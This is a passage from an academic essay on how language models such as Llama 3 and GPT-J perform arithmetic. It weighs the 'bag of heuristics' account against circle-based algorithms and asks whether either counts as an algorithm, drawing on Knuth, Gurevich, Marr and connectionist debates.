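Removing the circle with a period of 2 mainly makes the model more likely to give an answer that is off by one, as Feucht and colleagues observed when they removed the two parity neurons. Removing the circle with a period of 5 should do the same for answers that are off by two. Without the circle with a period of 100, the model should get the tens digit wrong more often, unless the linear part of the helix compensates.

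A bag of rules could produce the same errors on average. If a model loses its rules for odd and even results, the numbers next to the correct answer should gain on it, as they do in the Clock model. The two accounts differ in how consistent the errors should be across totals. In the Clock model, the correct answer's lead over another number depends only on the distance between them, so the pattern should be the same for a total of 65 as for 42 or 118. If the model learned its rules separately, some should be stronger than others, and the damage should vary from one total to the next, which an average over many sums would hide.

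A finer test would remove the neurons for a single digit. If ten groups of neurons produce the circle with a period of 10, and each group writes towards its own digit with the wave-like activation described above, then a total ending in 4 also activates the groups for 3 and 5. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the circle, and removing the group for 5 should move totals ending in 4 about 14° towards 3. Answers ending in 3 should then become more likely relative to those ending in 5. If "ends in 5" is a separate rule, removing it should make no difference to totals ending in 4.

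This experiment has to target the neurons that produce the position of the sum, such as those in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Even in a model that adds by the Clock, later neurons that only use the position could each respond to one digit, so removing them would look like removing separate rules.

Researchers could also compare sums with the same total. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J makes its mistakes when it turns the position of the sum into logits. If so, 27 + 38 and 12 + 53 should tend to fail together, because both have the position of 65. If only one fails, the cause could be late rules about individual numbers or an error in producing the position. To tell these apart, researchers could copy the position of the total from the failed run into the successful one. If the successful run then makes the same mistake, the model went wrong while adding. If its answer stays correct,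 something other than the position of the sum caused the failure.

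## Whether an unordered set of rules counts as an algorithm

Even if such experiments showed that Llama 3 subtracts with separate rules, researchers could disagree about whether to call its method an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, while Lin and colleagues guessed that OthelloGPT's "learned algorithm is just a bag of independent heuristics".

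The two groups reported similar kinds of rules, so they differ partly in wording. Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with "robust" algorithms, methods that a model can reuse and that generalise to new problems, such as the column addition children learn. Lin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a single succinct algorithm. Neither group denies that the network follows a definite procedure.

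### The bag in three lines

For a problem with the numbers *a* and *b*, we can write the procedure as a short program:

1. For every rule *i*, work out its strength *w*ᵢ on this problem, which is zero if the rule doesn't apply.
2. For every candidate answer *c*, add up the votes: *S*(*c*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*c*), where *v*ᵢ(*c*) is how much rule *i* favours *c*.
3. Return the candidate with the highest total.

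In Llama 3, *w*ᵢ is a neuron's activation and *v*ᵢ(*c*) is the effect of its output vector on the logit of *c*. Lines 2 and 3 are close to what the model does with its direct heuristics, but line 1 leaves a lot out. A programmer could test whether the result ends in 8 by subtracting 68 from 226 and looking at the last digit, but the program would then already have the answer, 158, and wouldn't need to count votes.

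So the three lines describe a way to subtract only if line 1 uses something easier than subtraction. That is possible in principle, because the last digit or rough size of the difference is easier to work out than its exact value.

### Three standard accounts

The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave five conditions for an algorithm in *The Art of Computer Programming*, a textbook series that began in 1968. Courses still teach them, including one at the University of Washington.

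- Finiteness: the process ends after a finite number of steps. With 3,200 rules and 1,001 possible answers, line 2 takes about 3.2 million multiplications.
- Definiteness: each step has a precise definition. The model's weights define every *w*ᵢ exactly. The labels that researchers give the neurons don't, because a neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" may miss some of those results and respond to others.
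- Input: the process starts from given quantities, here two numbers and an operation.
- Output: the process produces a result that has a specified relation to the input.
- Effectiveness: the steps are basic enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. Multiplying, adding and comparing decimals all qualify, although line 2 alone would take 37 days at one multiplication a second.

Only the output condition causes difficulty, because whether the bag meets it depends on which relation is specified. The smaller Llama 3 fails to output "the difference between the two numbers" on 4% of subtractions, but the bag always outputs "the number with the most votes". Similarly, a child who forgets to borrow follows a definite procedure that computes something other than the difference.

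Logicians use a stricter term, "effective method", for a procedure that always gives the correct answer to problems of a certain class. Llama 3's bag of heuristics isn't an effective method for subtraction because it makes errors. A bag that also used voting but made no errors would be one.

Knuth's conditions don't explain what makes a definition precise or a step basic. Yuri Gurevich, in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), proposed a mathematical account instead. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had already formalised which functions a procedure can compute, but Gurevich objected that "there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes". He requires three things of a sequential algorithm:

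- It moves through a series of states in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of objects with functions and relations defined on them. Renaming the objects makes no difference.
- A fixed, finite list of expressions determines what changes at each step. A program that inspects an entire network of any size in a single step fails this test.

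Gurevich proves that an abstract state machine can reproduce, step for step, anything that meets these requirements. The machine's program consists of updates, such as "set *x* to 5", and the machine can make a block of them at the same time.

The bag of rules fits this framework if each rule has its own place to store its strength and a later step adds up the votes. The rules can't all write to one shared total, because the machine makes no change at all when two updates in a block would store different values in the same place. The machine makes 3,200 updates in the first step, 1,001 in the second and one in the third. Since these numbers are fixed, a fixed list of expressions is enough.

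Marr requires only a representation and a process, so an unordered set of rules easily qualifies. The strengths of the rules represent the problem, and the process is to add up their votes and pick the answer with the highest total.

### Order within a step

Being unordered doesn't by itself disqualify a set of rules from being an algorithm. The updates in a parallel block have no order, and some algorithms depend on this. Order can seem necessary because people often compare algorithms to recipes.

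One of Gurevich's examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each step replaces *a* with *b* and, at the same time, replaces *b* with the remainder of *a* divided by *b*. Starting from 12 and 9, the method reaches 9 and 3, then 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. If a machine made the replacements one after the other, it would first change *a* to 9, then divide 9 by 9, get a remainder of 0, and wrongly answer 9. Gurevich also notes that a Turing machine's whole program can be written as one parallel block.

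The bag has some order, because the votes come after the rules and the choice comes after the votes. Within line 1, no rule depends on another rule's result. In line 2, the order of addition doesn't affect the total, apart from small rounding differences. For Llama 3, a more realistic program would have sixteen blocks of 200 rules, one block for each of the later layers, because a rule in one layer can use information from the layers before it.

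A person applying the rules by hand would have to take them in some order. Whether each order is a different algorithm depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. Gurevich considers two programs that set *x* to 1 and *y* to 2 in opposite orders. Under his definition, they are different algorithms, but he says a coarser definition would serve his purposes just as well.

The Clock algorithm also fits the three-line program. Its score for a candidate *c* at frequency *f* is

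cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*) = cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b*)/*n*) cos(2π*fc*/*n*) + sin(2π*f*(*a* + *b*)/*n*) sin(2π*fc*/*n*).

Each product has one factor that depends on the problem and one that depends on the candidate, like *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*c*). A network that uses five frequencies therefore counts votes from ten rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a related point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they use the five frequencies as a small example of parallel calculations that jointly produce an answer. Most researchers would call the Clock an algorithm, so neither voting nor a lack of order can disqualify the bag.

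### The objection from lookup tables

The strongest argument against calling a bag of heuristics an algorithm is that, by these definitions, a lookup table is one too. Its program is a single line that returns the stored entry for *a* and *b*, which is finite, definite and easy to carry out. In Gurevich's framework, the table is a fixed function and the program is one update.

We can write the table as a bag of rules, one for each entry, such as "if the problem is 226 − 68, favour 158". Any method that handles a finite number of problems has an equivalent bag. If the bag, the table and the Clock all count as algorithms, then learning that Llama 3 uses an algorithm tells us almost nothing about how it subtracts.

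Gurevich's account is deliberately broad. Wolfgang Reisig, another computer scientist, describes abstract state machines as a framework for "an amazingly liberal notion of algorithms". *Exact Exploration* (2024) points out that the same requirements cover idealised calculations with real numbers and geometric constructions with compass and straightedge. Since the 1960s, the notion of an algorithm has also expanded to include probabilistic and quantum algorithms, so Gurevich now calls the sequential kind "basic" in *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025).

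An algorithm in this sense can also treat a powerful operation as a single step. Gurevich's example is a program that multiplies two matrices in one step and leaves the details to whoever implements it. By the same reasoning, "return *a* − *b*" is a one-step algorithm for subtraction, but it doesn't explain how a language model subtracts.

The objection shows that calling an unordered set of rules an algorithm is uninformative by itself, but not that all such descriptions are equally uninformative. At least four properties could make one more informative than a table: it is short, it gives correct answers to new problems, it uses the same parts in many cases, and there is a reason why its steps solve the problem.

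### How short the bag is

A complete addition table for totals up to 1,000 needs 501,501 entries, because one ordered pair of whole numbers adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on up to 1,001 pairs that add up to 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 neurons for addition in the later layers of Llama 3, or about one for every 157 entries.

But a neuron is much larger than a table entry. Each neuron in Llama 3's gated layers has three lists of 4,096 weights, two for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it. The 3,200 neurons therefore hold 3,200 × 3 × 4,096 = 39,321,600 weights, or about 78 for every entry in the table.

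The length of the shortest description from which someone could reproduce the answers is a better measure than the number of neurons or weights. Counting neurons ignores how much each one contains, and counting weights includes everything the neurons do in other tasks. The following table gives rough lengths, assuming 10 bits for an answer, 16 for a weight and 40 for a rule, which is enough to record the rule's type, limits and strength.

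| Description | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Table of 501,501 answers | 5.0 million |
| All the weights of 3,200 neurons | 629 million |
| 3,200 short rules | 128,000 |
| 3,200 short rules, with corrections for 10% of the sums | 1.6 million |

The last row allows for rules that sometimes give the wrong answer. Each correction takes 29 bits, 19 to identify the sum and 10 to give the right answer. On these assumptions, the rules could get about a third of the sums wrong before a lookup table of the answers became the shorter description.

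The bag is therefore much shorter than the table if short rules can replace the neurons, and much longer if only the full weights can. Nikankin and colleagues' main experiments don't show which is true, because they removed the neurons that matched a label and didn't replace them with what the label predicts. Singh and colleagues replaced some of OthelloGPT's neurons this way, with good results. Lin and colleagues had proposed rebuilding the whole network by hand from its rules. Doing the same for Llama 3's arithmetic would show how much of the method the labels describe.

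The comparison also depends on the range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers up to 300, which form 90,601 ordered pairs. A table of those sums would be only about seven times as long as the list of 3,200 short rules.

An ideal bag could be far smaller than the one in Llama 3. It could have one rule for each range of ten numbers (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) and one for each last digit. A range and a last digit together identify exactly one number, so 111 rules are enough for answers up to 1,000. For answers up to 10,000, the bag needs 1,011 rules, while the table grows to about 50 million entries. The column method needs the same 200 facts about adding two digits, with or without a carried 1, and the same rule for moving to the next column, however large the numbers are. Even an ideal bag of this type therefore falls between a table and a general procedure in how much it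 grows.

Training can lead a network to replace a lookup table with a shorter method. Beckmann and Queloz describe how this happened when Nanda and colleagues trained their small network on addition modulo 113. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

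Nanda and colleagues found that the network gradually built the angle-adding circuit while it still relied on memorised answers. A training penalty on large weights eventually removed the memorised answers but not the circuit. A full table for this task has 12,769 entries, whereas the circuit needs only a few frequencies and one formula.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models face little pressure to limit the number of mechanisms they learn, partly because they can memorise so much. This could explain why Llama 3 has thousands of arithmetic neurons when a much smaller set of rules would be enough in principle. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing otherwise identical language models with more and less room for such rules.

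### New problems

A short description isn't much use if it fails on problems outside the examples used to build it. In the modular addition experiment, the researchers withheld some sums from training, so a table of the training examples couldn't have answered them. Researchers couldn't withhold sums from Llama 3, because Meta had already trained it. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that Llama 3 uses a table, and the argument against a table has to come from the patterns in its neurons.

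An algorithm doesn't always have to be right. A probabilistic test for prime numbers may occasionally accept a number that isn't prime, but mathematicians can prove an upper limit on how often this happens. Llama 3's 4% error rate in subtraction, by contrast, was measured only on numbers up to 300, and there is no guarantee that it holds for larger ones.

Nikankin and colleagues think that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to generalise to every result in arithmetic. The claim about arithmetic is right for rules that cover a fixed range, since a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 4,158. It is less convincing for rules about the last digit of a sum, which hold for numbers of any length. A model could therefore have some rules that work for all numbers and others that stop working beyond a certain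 size.

Whether an algorithm must handle inputs of unlimited size is open to debate. In his 1967 textbook on computability, Hartley Rogers listed this requirement among those on which he expected less agreement. If we required it, no method for Othello could be an algorithm, because the board has only 64 squares.

### Parts that serve many cases

A table entry answers one problem, while a rule about results between 150 and 180 can help with thousands. Beckmann and Queloz give a clearer example of reuse, the induction head. This circuit continues a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, the circuit promotes "Jordan". It works in two steps:

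1. At "Jordan", an attention head in an early layer records that the previous token was "Michael".
2. At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer looks for a token that followed an earlier "Michael". It finds "Jordan" and raises its logit.

The same two steps complete "Marie Curie" or a string of random tokens. The circuit doesn't store these sequences, so its description stays the same length no matter how many it can continue. Most people would readily call it an algorithm, although it is far simpler than subtraction.

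Researchers can also look for reuse without first identifying any rules. Beckmann and Queloz report a 2025 study in which Jack Merullo and colleagues measured how much a model's average error over many inputs increases after small changes to its weights. Changing weights that the model uses in many cases should increase this average more than changing weights that matter only in special cases.

When Merullo and colleagues removed the components with small effects, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that the distinction between shared and special-purpose parts corresponds to something in the model. But shared parts could still implement many unrelated rules, so a method that reuses parts isn't necessarily compact.

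### Why adding up votes can work

We can explain why the column method gives the right answer by reference to place value, and why the Clock does by reference to the identities for sines and cosines. A bag can have an explanation of this kind too. Suppose each rule gives the same number of votes to every answer it favours. The bag is then certain to choose the right answer if two conditions hold:

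- every rule that applies to the problem favours the right answer;
- for each wrong answer, at least one of those rules doesn't favour it.

Only the right answer then receives every available vote. This proof doesn't depend on the order of the rules. Ranges of ten and last digits meet both conditions, so an ideal bag of heuristics can be as well founded as the column method.

The rules in Llama 3 are less reliable. A neuron may respond to a problem that doesn't fit its rule, and then it may favour a wrong answer. The right answer *r* still beats a wrong answer *c* as long as

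votes for *r* from rules that don't favour *c* > votes for *c* from rules that don't favour *r*.

With many overlapping rules, a few mistaken votes are less likely to reverse the result, which might be another reason the model has so many. But the inequality has to hold for every problem and every wrong answer. The labels are too imprecise to establish that, so a researcher has to add up the actual votes, which largely amounts to running the model.

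A full explanation also has to cover line 1 of the program. If the neurons detect results ending in 8 from positions on circles, the rules work mainly because of the mathematics of the circles. If the neurons rely on thousands of separate associations instead, there may be no general reason the rules work, and an explanation could only list the associations that training happened to reinforce.

On present evidence, the rules in Llama 3 are more informative than a lookup table, mainly because each rule applies to many problems. They are less informative than the column method, because nobody has shown that a short version of the rules works or that they hold beyond the tested range. This evidence better supports Nikankin and colleagues' more careful claim, that the model doesn't use a robust algorithm, than the title of their paper.

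### Several mechanisms for one answer

Beckmann and Queloz ask when a model's internal mechanisms amount to understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. The most advanced kind, which they call principled understanding, requires a model to replace memorised cases with a compact circuit that solves a whole class of problems. Their main example is the network that learned modular addition.

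They think large language models usually work less neatly, through a "motley mix" of mechanisms that ranges from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to principled circuits. These mechanisms mostly run in parallel, without central control, and their combined effect produces the answer.

This can also happen outside arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, including football. The name promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Neither path uses the whole question, but both support "basketball", much as a range and a last digit both support 158.

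Beckmann and Queloz cite the same four studies of ordinary addition, including the one by Nikankin and colleagues, first to suggest that real models, like the small network, calculate with several frequencies, and later as examples of many independent heuristics. These uses are compatible, because a mixture can contain both. But they show how easily the same findings can support either description when no one has established how short or general the rules are.

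The mixture of mechanisms affects how far a model can be trusted. Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can't tell from a model's success on many problems whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow rules. Even if researchers find a principled circuit, other mechanisms may outweigh it. They cite research on logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that handled logical form correctly but was still influenced by content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that classed apples as "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one that classed them as fruits.

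Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but they think people can override them and look for simpler explanations. They conclude that a model's understanding can't justify the same trust as a person's when it is mixed in with shallower heuristics.

This argument is strongest for open-ended tasks. For addition up to 1,000, a computer can check all 501,501 sums, and a bag of heuristics that gets them all right is as reliable on those sums as the column method. No one can check every logical argument or every question in ordinary language. There, confidence about new problems requires knowing why the method works and having evidence that it, rather than a competing mechanism, determines the answer.

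## Whether every information-processing system has a useful algorithmic description

To explain why a method works, we need a description of it that is simpler than the system that carries it out. Some systems may have no such description. Marr (1977) raised this possibility in an essay on what should count as a result in AI research, published in *Artificial Intelligence* five years before *Vision*.

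### Clean theories and folding proteins

Marr's example of a well-understood computation is the Fourier transform. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to compute it, and several algorithms can compute it. The Fast Fourier Transform works through a series of steps, while an optical device can produce the same result in parallel. Marr says that a problem has a Type 1 theory when it separates like this into a theory of what to compute and a choice of algorithms.

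Marr saw no reason why every problem that living things solve should have such a theory. Sometimes many processes act at the same time, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". He called such an account a Type 2 theory.

His main candidate was predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, and many forces act on it as it moves in a fluid. At any moment only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage. In Marr's view, the most promising research of the time used brute force, modelling the chain and the forces in detail and running the model until the shape stopped changing.

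Marr suspected that parts of vision were similar. Separating an object from its background may take many techniques, which researchers would have to work out one by one. He thought evolution made this likely, because animals gained new visual abilities over time, each helping them survive in a wider range of conditions. Pythia-6.9B also built up its arithmetic rules gradually. But gradual change can also produce a compact circuit, as it did in the small network trained on modular addition.

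Marr described the two types as the ends of a spectrum. He also warned that failing to find a clean theory doesn't show that none exists. A large, clumsy program can solve a problem while hiding the important decisions among many minor ones. A long inventory of neurons could hide a simple rule in the same way, as a list of legal-move patterns in Othello can hide the one rule they all follow from.

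By this standard, the methods that networks use in the main studies fall at different points on the spectrum. Llama-3.1-8B's method of answering questions about months is close to the clean end, because a causal model with a few variables predicted the results of most swaps. OthelloGPT's method of finding legal moves is also fairly close. Its method of reconstructing the board seems further away, because at least one of its local rules gives wrong results that later layers correct.

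Arithmetic in Llama 3 is harder to classify. As in protein folding, many parts act together, but each part matters less. Removing all the neurons that matched one rule only modestly reduced accuracy on the relevant sums. If most rules are dispensable for most sums, a simplified account could leave out many of them and still predict most of the answers, though it might not predict the errors.

### The odd case of addition

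Addition has a clean theory, because the conditions that Marr derived from shopping determine the operation completely. It therefore seems odd that a network might add through the interaction of thousands of rules, with no simpler description of how it does so.

The oddity disappears if we separate the theory of a problem from the theory of a system that solves it. Marr's Type 1 theories are about problems, while Nikankin and colleagues studied particular models. Arithmetic explains why 158 is the right answer to 226 − 68, but not which subtractions the smaller Llama 3 gets wrong, or why. To explain those errors, we need a theory of the function the model computes, which agrees with subtraction on most inputs but not all. That function could be a Type 2 case even though subtraction isn't.

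Marr took a similar view of people. When we do mental arithmetic, he wrote, "we are doing something well, but it is not arithmetic", and he thought researchers were far from understanding any part of it. He advised them to start with things people do fluently and without thinking, such as seeing, because he found it hard to imagine how people could do these things reliably without a sound underlying method.

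The larger Llama 3 is almost always right on numbers up to 300, but this is weak evidence that it has a sound method too, because a stored table could be just as reliable.

Marr also cautioned in his essay that a theory may usually predict performance and still be quite different in nature from the true explanation. The vision researcher Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics, such as how often pairs of points have particular brightnesses. The theory was neat and fitted much of the evidence, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred an untidier account with many separate grouping processes.

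The Clock account of GPT-J is in a similar position. In patching tests for addition, the helix recovered most, but not all, of the effect of the real activations. The gap could arise because the model uses circles imprecisely, or because the circles summarise a messier process, as Julesz's statistics did.

### Rival algorithms or mere implementation

Psychologists argued in 1985 about whether a neural network could describe the mind's methods at all. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of memory in which each memory is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many memories. In a rival model, John Morton's logogen model, words have their own detectors, called logogens. Donald Broadbent responded to the network model in *A question of levels* (1985).

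According to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), Broadbent accepted that the brain probably stores memories in this distributed way, but held that this was a fact about physical implementation and that psychology should concern itself with the computational level. On that view, psychological experiments would have no bearing on the network model. Someone could similarly argue that Llama 3's method is simply subtraction, and that its heuristics and circles only implement it.

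Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level. Psychologists ask which problems people find hard, how long they take and how their performance declines under poor conditions. A computational-level description doesn't explain these things, because it specifies only which function a person computes. Two programs for sorting a list, for example, always give the same result, but one may take much longer on a long list. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore claimed that their model and Morton's were competing accounts at the algorithmic level.

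They also answered colleagues who compared networks to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. These colleagues thought psychologists could state the same theory more briefly in a high-level language such as Pascal. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the two descriptions are certain to match exactly only if someone wrote the program in Pascal and compiled it. Most possible assembly programs could not have come from a Pascal compiler. This argument applies well to Llama 3. Its weights came from training, and nobody first wrote its arithmetic as a procedure, so we can't assume that there is a simpler original program to recover.

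Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, where Newton's mechanics is a convenient approximation to quantum theory, accurate for large objects but wrong for very small ones. Similarly, a logogen might be an approximate description of something that emerges from many units. Supporters of the logogen model had to decide whether a word has one logogen or three. The network model doesn't require an exact number, and Rumelhart and McClelland were content for it to contain the equivalent of half a logogen. Counts of the rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same problem, because the number depends on the size of the transcoder.

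The levels are also less independent in their account than in Broadbent's, because facts about the hardware can rule out some algorithms, even though they don't identify the right one. An algorithm that needs more than about one sequential step per millisecond is a poor candidate for the brain, because neurons are too slow. Similarly, the fact that OthelloGPT has only eight layers counts against any method that replays the game move by move.

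The reply to Broadbent is convincing as an interpretation of Marr. It shows that a description of a network can belong to the algorithmic level, but not that the description will be useful. Rumelhart and McClelland had designed their model and could state its equations on a page. The equations of a transformer are also short, but they are the same for every task, and Llama 3's ability to subtract lies in its billions of weights.

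The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because nobody can yet predict where a list of Llama 3's rules will be wrong. Physicists know when Newton's mechanics will fail, and Rumelhart and McClelland treat this as part of what makes it a good approximation. They also conceded that distributed models and models with a separate unit for each item might be hard to distinguish by experiment, much as rules and circles are now.

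### Rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky, who had suggested the comparison with physics to them, developed it into a general hypothesis. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he defends a version of connectionism, the approach that models thinking with networks of simple units. He distinguishes a conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level, which describes the activity of individual units.

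According to his hypothesis, intuitive thinking has a complete, formal and precise description only at the subconceptual level. A description in ordinary concepts will leave something out, be informal or hold only approximately. The exception is a person who consciously follows instructions one at a time, as a beginner does. With practice, the beginner's connections change until, as an expert, they no longer need the instructions. On this view, a language model resembles the beginner when it writes out each step of its borrowing and the expert when it answers in a single pass.

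One of Smolensky's examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some of its units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Other units, which he calls knowledge atoms, each represent one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow.

One of these laws is Ohm's law, which states that voltage equals current multiplied by resistance. Each of the three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, of which 13 are consistent with the law. For example, if the current stays the same and the resistance rises, the voltage must rise. If the current rises and the resistance falls, the voltage may rise, fall or stay the same. The network represents the law only as a collection of allowed combinations, with no unit for the law itself.

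Each connection in the network is a soft constraint. It pushes a unit towards one value, but other connections can outweigh it, so no constraint determines the unit's value by itself. The rules in a bag of heuristics work in much the same way.

The network's units revise their values hundreds of times before they settle. If the question has a single correct answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer. It also settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a conventional program that applies the laws one after another. An observer could easily conclude that the network stores Ohm's law as a rule.

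If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, and may violate Ohm's law as a result. If it has too little time, its answers get gradually worse. Smolensky contrasts this with systems that apply strict rules, which may deduce anything from contradictory information and nothing from incomplete information. Ohm's law therefore describes the network's behaviour under good conditions, while the soft constraints also account for its behaviour when information is contradictory or time is short.

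We can apply the same test to language models by looking at their failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month, patching often still revealed the correct total, so the account that the model adds first and then converts the total remained informative. Nikankin and colleagues' study of Llama 3 is less informative here because it excluded the long numbers on which a set of rules should fail.

The electrical network supports Smolensky's hypothesis less well than it may appear to. He and his colleague built the physics into it, so everything it contains can be described briefly as one atom for each combination that the laws allow. How it settles can also be described precisely, as a search for the state that best fits the constraints. This search is an algorithm, though it doesn't apply Ohm's law step by step. A network that learns its constraints from examples may have no such short description,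 and we can't tell from the electrical network whether it does.

Smolensky presents his view as a hypothesis and says that a "hunch" motivates the search for alternatives to unconscious rules. He expected a proper test to take at least a decade. The hypothesis is limited to concepts that people consciously use. A position on a circle with a period of 10 is neither such a concept nor the activity of a single unit. An exact account of addition in terms of circles would therefore not weaken his doubts about ordinary rules, but it would show that researchers don't have to go down to individual neurons.

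### People who use several methods

People also solve problems with a mixture of methods. In the 1980s the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler studied how young children add small numbers. An established theory held that they count up from the larger number, so a child given 2 + 5 thinks "six, seven". Siegler found that the same child might do this on one problem, count from one on another, and remember the answer to a third. Solution times averaged over all the problems fitted the theory well, even though the children counted up from the larger number on only a minority of them.

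The result shows that an average success rate can be ambiguous. If swaps between two prompts work 85% of the time, the model may be using one method that occasionally fails, or different methods for different questions, only some of which fit the proposed account. Researchers can test this by checking whether the failures cluster on particular questions.

Each of the children's strategies is a procedure, and Siegler went on to model how children choose between them. He didn't conclude that children lack an algorithmic level. But his findings are an imperfect precedent for Llama 3's bag of heuristics, because its rules act together and most of them can't produce an answer alone. A child normally uses one strategy at a time, and each strategy can produce an answer without the others.

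The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's description of perception as a "bag of tricks" is a closer comparison. He argued that evolution had given the visual system many simple shortcuts, each of which could fail but which worked well enough together. In his view, researchers wouldn't discover these shortcuts by working out the ideal way to recover a scene from an image.

This is mainly an objection to using the computational level as a guide. An account of the tricks would still describe how the visual system gets from an image to a perception, which is what Marr wanted from the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues note that some supporters of neural networks as models of the mind have raised a related doubt, arguing that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation, meaning no account of why the behaviour suits its purpose.

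The task therefore explains less about the method when a system uses a bag of heuristics. The theory of addition helps explain why each step in a cash register is there, but some steps in a bag of heuristics may be there only because evolution or training happened to produce them. The neuron in OthelloGPT that responds to A4, B4 and C4 may be an example, because the rules of Othello give no reason to treat those squares differently from any other line.

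### Where to draw the line in a language model

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about where the algorithmic level begins. Ku and colleagues think neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may include parts of both. They mention proposals by Allen Newell and John Anderson to divide the middle level into an algorithm and the architecture that runs it. This division would help with arithmetic. Every transformer adds contributions to a residual stream, so that step is part of the architecture, while the algorithm is the choice of which ranges, digits or circles to use.

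At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues mostly recommend methods from psychology, such as analysing errors. In one example, image-processing models easily found a target with a distinctive feature among other objects. When only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguished the target, the models did worse as the number of other objects increased. People show the same pattern when they take in many objects at once and confuse which features belong together. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel. This claim about the models' method is useful even though it doesn't list steps in order.

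However, their classification seems to depend more on how researchers obtained a finding than on what it is about. They place circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, but also credit this kind of research with discovering "distributed, multi-part algorithms". The experiments on months, for example, altered activations directly, but they established the order of two steps.

In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls Marr's scheme a leaky abstraction when applied to language models, using the programmers' term for a simplification that fails to hide the details beneath it. Angelou considers the scheme useful, but argues that where to draw the boundary between two levels tends to be a choice that researchers have to justify.

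In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly treats circuits as evidence about the algorithm, unlike Ku and colleagues, and assigns only the transformer design and its hardware to the implementation level.

Some findings don't depend on where we draw the boundary between levels. For example, removing the two parity neurons in Llama-3.1-8B makes neighbouring answers more likely, whichever level we assign them to. And if a boundary needs an argument, it is still unclear what a good argument would be. Angelou's proposal is pragmatist, which suggests judging a boundary by its usefulness. Different purposes could then favour different boundaries. Someone predicting a model's errors might need to describe individual neurons, while someone comparing two models might do better with circles.

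Kelly makes the strongest claim for a middle level. He objects to the common description of language models as pattern-matching engines because it describes what training rewards but not the system it produces. He compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

He finds fault with three existing accounts:

- Treating the model as a predictor of text explains many of its errors but not its internal structure.
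- Treating it as a set of circuits explains particular behaviours, but a list of parts isn't a theory of the whole machine.
- Treating it as something like a mind fits its successes better than its failures, such as large drops in performance when a familiar task changes slightly.

Kelly concludes that the evidence requires a theory between the training objective and the hardware, but accepts that no unified one exists yet. He compares the situation to Sadi Carnot's, who worked out what a theory of heat engines would have to explain before physicists had statistical mechanics. He proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which preserve the statistical structure of human writing but lose the links between statements and the evidence for them.

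The circuits that Kelly cites are good evidence that language models have internal structure worth describing, but weaker evidence that one theory will cover a whole model. Marr's Type 2 cases also have definite parts with definite effects, but they lack a simpler account of how the parts work together. A model could contain an induction head, angle addition and thousands of unrelated shortcuts without having any single method. "Compression" is also too general to help with a particular task. A table, a bag of heuristics and the Clock could all be compressed forms of the sums in a model's training text, so we can't tell from the term which one Llama 3 uses.

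Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose that symbolic systems describe the problems that people and language models have to solve. These systems, such as logic, grammar and arithmetic, manipulate separate symbols according to explicit rules. The proposal places them at Marr's computational level, and places the processes a neural network uses to approximate the solutions at the algorithmic level. On this view, the rules of arithmetic can be the right theory of the task even if nothing in Llama 3 follows them.

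They mainly argue that networks now do many things researchers once thought required symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that never appeared in its training text. People are also less systematic than symbolic theories imply. They use heuristics that depart from the ideal rules, and like language models, they judge an argument's logic partly by whether its content seems plausible. Griffiths and colleagues expect neural networks to account for such behaviour more precisely than purely symbolic models do.

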